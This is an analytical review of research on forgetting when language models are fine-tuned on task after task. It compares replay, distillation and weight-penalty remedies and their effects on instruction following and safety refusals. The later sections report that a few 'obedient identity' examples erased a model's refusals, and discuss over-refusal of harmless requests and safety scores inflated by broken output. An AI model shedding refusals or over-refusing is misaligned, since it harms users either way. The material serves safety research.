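A model tuned on one task after another can lose general instruction following in three main ways. It can become terse, apply the last task's format to everything, or ignore constraints. Suppose a user asks for a numbered list of three bakery names without the word "bread", and the starting model answers correctly. After training on short factual answers, the model might give a single name. After training on multiple-choice questions, it might reply "B". It might also format the list correctly but include "Daily Bread".

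Real models fail in similar ways. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) trained three models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters on 9,600 question-and-answer pairs about recent biomedical or engineering facts. They then tested the models on IFEval, a set of instructions with conditions that a script can check. One prompt asked for a letter, all in lower case, urging a friend to vote. SmolLM3-3B wrote 155 words before training. Afterwards, it wrote one eight-word sentence that began with a capital letter. Its IFEval accuracy fell from 71% to 9% after training on the biomedical facts.

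Across the three models and two subjects, the typical IFEval response shrank from 190 words to 20. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, so the models seem to have learned the length of these answers as well as the facts in them. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports the same effect in Qwen3-4B, where the average response fell from 1,721 characters to 572.

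Brevity alone doesn't explain the failures. Pass rates fell by 11 points on length conditions, but by at least 55 points on conditions about structure or required content. On BBH's reasoning puzzles, the share of answers the scoring script couldn't parse rose from 6% to 45%. Accuracy on MMLU, which Shi and colleagues scored from the probabilities of the answer options, barely changed.

### Wrong format or lost knowledge

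*SEFE* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of forgetting in models that take images as well as text. In superficial forgetting, the model responds in the wrong format, such as with a word when the question asks for an option's letter, but may retain the knowledge needed to answer. In essential forgetting, the format is right but the content is wrong. Superficial forgetting can hide essential forgetting. For example, if a model answers a science question with the coordinates of a box in the image, the response doesn't show whether the model has retained the relevant knowledge.

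They tested a remedy for each kind of forgetting on LLaVA-1.5, which they trained on eight tasks in turn. For superficial forgetting, they rewrote 20% of each task's examples into four other answer styles, from yes-or-no to a detailed explanation. For essential forgetting, they found the largest 2% of the entries in each finished adapter's weight change, then penalised changes to the same entries when training later adapters.

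| Training | Average final accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected LoRA | 41.6 | −28.6 |
| With varied answer styles | 47.9 | −20.3 |
| With varied styles and the weight penalty | 58.6 | −10.5 |

The difference is clearer on individual tasks. With full fine-tuning, accuracy on science questions ended at 3.0% without varied styles and 74.5% with them, so most of that loss was probably superficial. Accuracy at locating objects ended at zero either way.

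Each remedy may reduce both kinds of forgetting. Chen, Cong and colleagues note that varied styles may also make the weight changes smaller, which would protect knowledge. The weight penalty may also protect what the model learned about format. *CoIN*, which introduced the eight-task benchmark, attributes most of the forgetting to failed instruction alignment, but the larger gain in final accuracy here came from the weight penalty.

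Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, offer a way to tell the two apart in text models. They trained a model to answer questions about one group of invented people, then about a second group. Accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. At each checkpoint, they briefly retrained a copy on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to almost 100% at step 150 and was still 96% at the end. Because the retraining had not included the tested answers, the model had kept the facts but no longer gave them in the required way.

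*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for why models forget old answers and then recover them. The model's internal representations of different facts have a common part. If all the new answers come from one region of the vocabulary, each update pushes every representation towards that region, which makes old answers from elsewhere less likely. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared shift hurts its predictions, so training reverses it and the old answers return. Changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause a slower, lasting loss. The experiments covered factual recall, so applying this to answer formats is an inference, but it would explain why a task's score can collapse and then recover without further training on that task.

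The right remedy depends on whether the model has lost the answer format or the knowledge. If it has lost only the format, training on a few old examples or more varied answer styles may restore it, and tightly limiting weight changes would hinder new learning for little benefit. If it has lost the knowledge, the same training will produce wrong answers in the right format. A brief retraining test like the one Zheng and colleagues used can help a developer choose.

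### On-policy replay

Ordinary replay mixes the reference answers from old tasks into the new task's data. In May 2026, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, replaced those answers with the model's own:

1. After each task, the current checkpoint answers the training prompts from all earlier tasks.
2. A script scores each answer, either with the task's usual metric or by how probable the model found its own words.
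3. The highest-scoring answers go into the next task's training data, and training proceeds as usual.

The model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so replaying them produces small gradients, which point back towards the previous checkpoint. The smallest buffer held 50 examples in total across all earlier tasks.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues describe preserving instruction following as the objective that matters in practice, but they did not test it separately. They report only task scores and backward transfer over TRACE's eight stages. The table gives the published average score and the average recalculated from the eight task scores in the same results, using the 50-example buffer and the task-metric version of the method:

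| Model | Training | Published average | Recalculated average | Published backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unprotected | 55.02 | 57.68 | −13.93 |
| | Ordinary replay | 62.57 | 65.52 | −4.27 |
| | On-policy replay | 65.45 | 66.10 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-8B | Unprotected | 58.25 | 58.25 | −10.85 |
| | Ordinary replay | 65.89 | 65.89 | −3.37 |
| | On-policy replay | 68.10 | 67.98 | −1.97 |
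| Llama-3.1-8B | Unprotected | 50.78 | 50.78 | −17.07 |
| | Ordinary replay | 58.33 | 58.34 | −5.36 |
| | On-policy replay | 61.89 | 59.27 | −2.89 |

On-policy replay's lead over ordinary replay shrinks from 2.9 points to 0.6 on Qwen2.5 and from 3.6 to 0.9 on Llama-3.1. Backward transfer calculated from Qwen2.5's scores at each stage is −3.7 for ordinary replay and −3.0 for on-policy replay, an improvement of about a fifth instead of the published 46%.

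The Qwen3-8B results need checking too. In the version that scores answers by probability, Qwen3-8B scores exactly 2.58 points above Qwen2.5-7B on all eight tasks. Two separately trained models would not differ by the same amount on multiple-choice questions and German news, so these results shouldn't count as independent evidence.

Both kinds of replay help with format, though. Without protection, Qwen2.5's accuracy on the monetary-policy task fell to zero after training on science questions, recovered to 65.8% one task later and finished at 28.4%. With 50 replayed examples, accuracy never fell below 63% under either kind of replay.

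Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), a different team, also found little difference between on-policy and ordinary replay in *Stabilizing Language Models under Continual Learning via Condition-Anchored Distillation*. On Qwen3-4B, on-policy replay averaged 62.7 and ordinary replay averaged 62.6, both with backward transfer of −4.1.

### Format and correctness measured separately

Li and colleagues propose condition-anchored distillation, which stores only the prompts from earlier tasks. Before each new task, a frozen copy of the current model answers these prompts again. During training, the model must match the copy's probabilities for every next token, rather than just reproduce the text of its answers.

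Li and colleagues trained models on GSM8K maths problems, then on summarisation and creative writing, storing 64 prompts per old task. They measured how often the maths answers ended in the required format, four hash signs and the final number, and how often the number was right. When the hash signs were missing, their script took the last number in the answer, so a model could lose the format and still be marked correct.

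| Model | Correct just after maths | Later training | Correct at the end | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.3 | Unprotected | 10.1 | 0.4 |
| | | Distillation | 10.8 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.2 | Unprotected | 30.4 | 0.3 |
| | | Distillation | 24.0 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-4B (older run) | 75.8 | Unprotected | 8.4 | 0.0 |
| | | Distillation | 74.3 | 98.4 |

On the two smaller models, distillation preserved the format almost completely but did little or nothing for correctness. In all three training runs, the 1.7-billion-parameter model ended with fewer correct answers with distillation than without it. In Chen, Cong and colleagues' terms, the method prevented superficial forgetting but not essential forgetting. Measuring only format compliance would have made it look successful.

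The 4-billion-parameter result is far better, but it comes from an earlier experiment that Li and colleagues did not rerun. They warn that it does not show that the gain would hold when training updates all the weights. On TRACE, Qwen3-4B averaged 64.5 with distillation, about two points above either kind of replay, but that lead is no larger than the variation between runs.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested responses to harmful requests or over-refusal. Their stored prompts come from the tasks in the sequence, so neither method directly protects refusals or the starting model's handling of everyday requests. Both methods take their answers from the latest checkpoint, so they can't recover a behaviour that earlier training has already removed.

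### Replaying answers to general instructions

Shi and colleagues designed their method, InstructReplay, to directly protect the model's ability to handle everyday requests. The starting model answers each of 9,600 general instructions once, covering maths, code, translation, academic tasks and instruction following. While learning the new facts, the model is also trained to match the starting model's next-token probabilities on these saved answers.

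They compared this with applying the same constraint to other text. The figures are averages over the three models and two subjects. Learning is the gain in the percentage of questions about the new facts answered correctly, and general loss is the average decline on five tests of general ability:

| Where the model has to match the starting model | Learning | General loss | Change on IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
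| Nowhere (unprotected) | 15.2 | 28.1 | −44.9 |
| The new facts' own answers | 14.0 | 20.6 | −43.3 |
| Text generated without any prompt | 15.6 | 9.2 | −14.2 |
| Answers to general instructions | 15.5 | 2.4 | about −3 |

Which answers the model trained on mattered much more than whether it trained on them as ordinary text or by matching probabilities. Training on the saved answers as ordinary text did almost as well as matching probabilities, with a drop of 3.1 points in general instruction following. Replacing them with the instruction dataset's own answers increased the drop to 7.5 points, which suggests that the model keeps its old style best by training on examples of it.

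InstructReplay needs as many replayed examples as new ones in every update, whereas on-policy replay's smallest buffer was 1% of the size of the new task's data. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned each model once from its starting weights, so their results don't show how well the protection lasts over a series of tasks. The five tests also contain no harmful requests.

### Does protecting one behaviour protect the other?

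A model learns both instruction following and refusal before the sequence of tasks begins. Both apply to requests of every kind, and backward transfer measures neither. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that a model's grasp of how to answer a task mostly affects its first few output tokens, which is also where refusals begin. A new task that changes how answers open could therefore damage both.

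Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it an obedient identity, and its safety score on AdvBench fell from 100% to zero. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with the original model's refusals brought the score back to about 99%, although a model that had learned to refuse everything would score just as well. Freezing the lowest six layers during the harmful training cut the attack success rate from 99.8% to 1.2%. In a separate experiment, freezing the same layers raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average TRACE score from 47.4 to 51.9.

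This evidence is weaker than it looks because the TRACE score measures performance on the eight tasks, not general instruction following, and the two experiments used different models. Freezing may also have preserved safety by preventing the model from learning the ten examples at all.

Shi and colleagues' comparison suggests that preserving a model's behavior on one kind of text only partly protects its behavior on another. Matching the starting model on unprompted text cut the drop in IFEval score from about 45 points to 14, while matching it on answers to general instructions cut the drop to about 3. If the same holds for replay, replaying helpful answers to ordinary instructions would probably protect refusals less well than replaying refusals. Replaying refusals would probably do less than replaying ordinary answers to keep the model following instructions such as using numbered lists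 or lower-case letters. Replaying only helpful answers could even make a model more compliant with harmful requests, if Qi and colleagues are right that helpfulness and harmlessness compete. Nobody has tested this for InstructReplay.

Results from published fine-tuned models suggest that general ability and excessive refusal can change independently. Han and Takahashi found that general ability fell by an average of about 9 points in both the Llama and Qwen families. Excessive refusal worsened by an average of 20.1 points in the Qwen models but improved slightly in the Llama models. These averages cover models that developers tuned for many purposes, so they can't show what caused the difference.

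The safest course is to include both harmful requests with refusals and ordinary instructions with full answers in the replay buffer. This recommendation is based on the evidence above but has not been tested.

### Safety scores from a model that no longer answers properly

A model can score well on safety tests because it has stopped being useful. Researchers have measured this as over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests, as in the Mistral model that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained on supplied refusals.

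Broken instruction following could produce a less visible version of the same problem. A model that replied "B" to every request would never give a harmful answer, so its attack success rate would be zero. It would also never refuse, so its over-refusal rate would be zero too. Both scores would be perfect, and only a test of instruction following would reveal the failure.

Partial damage to instruction following could hide a real loss of refusals. Attack success rate is roughly the share of harmful requests the model answers, multiplied by the share of those answers that are coherent enough to be harmful. In an invented example, the starting model answers 5% of harmful requests, always coherently, so the rate is 5%. After training, it answers 50%, but only a fifth of its answers make sense, so the rate is 10%. If a developer then restores the answer format so that all its answers make sense,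 but doesn't restore its refusals, the rate rises to 50%. This pattern is plausible because some of the falls in attack success rate after training on code may have come from useless answers.

A developer who repairs instruction following should therefore repeat the safety tests afterwards. It would also help to sort the responses to harmful requests into refusals, harmful answers, and irrelevant or garbled text.
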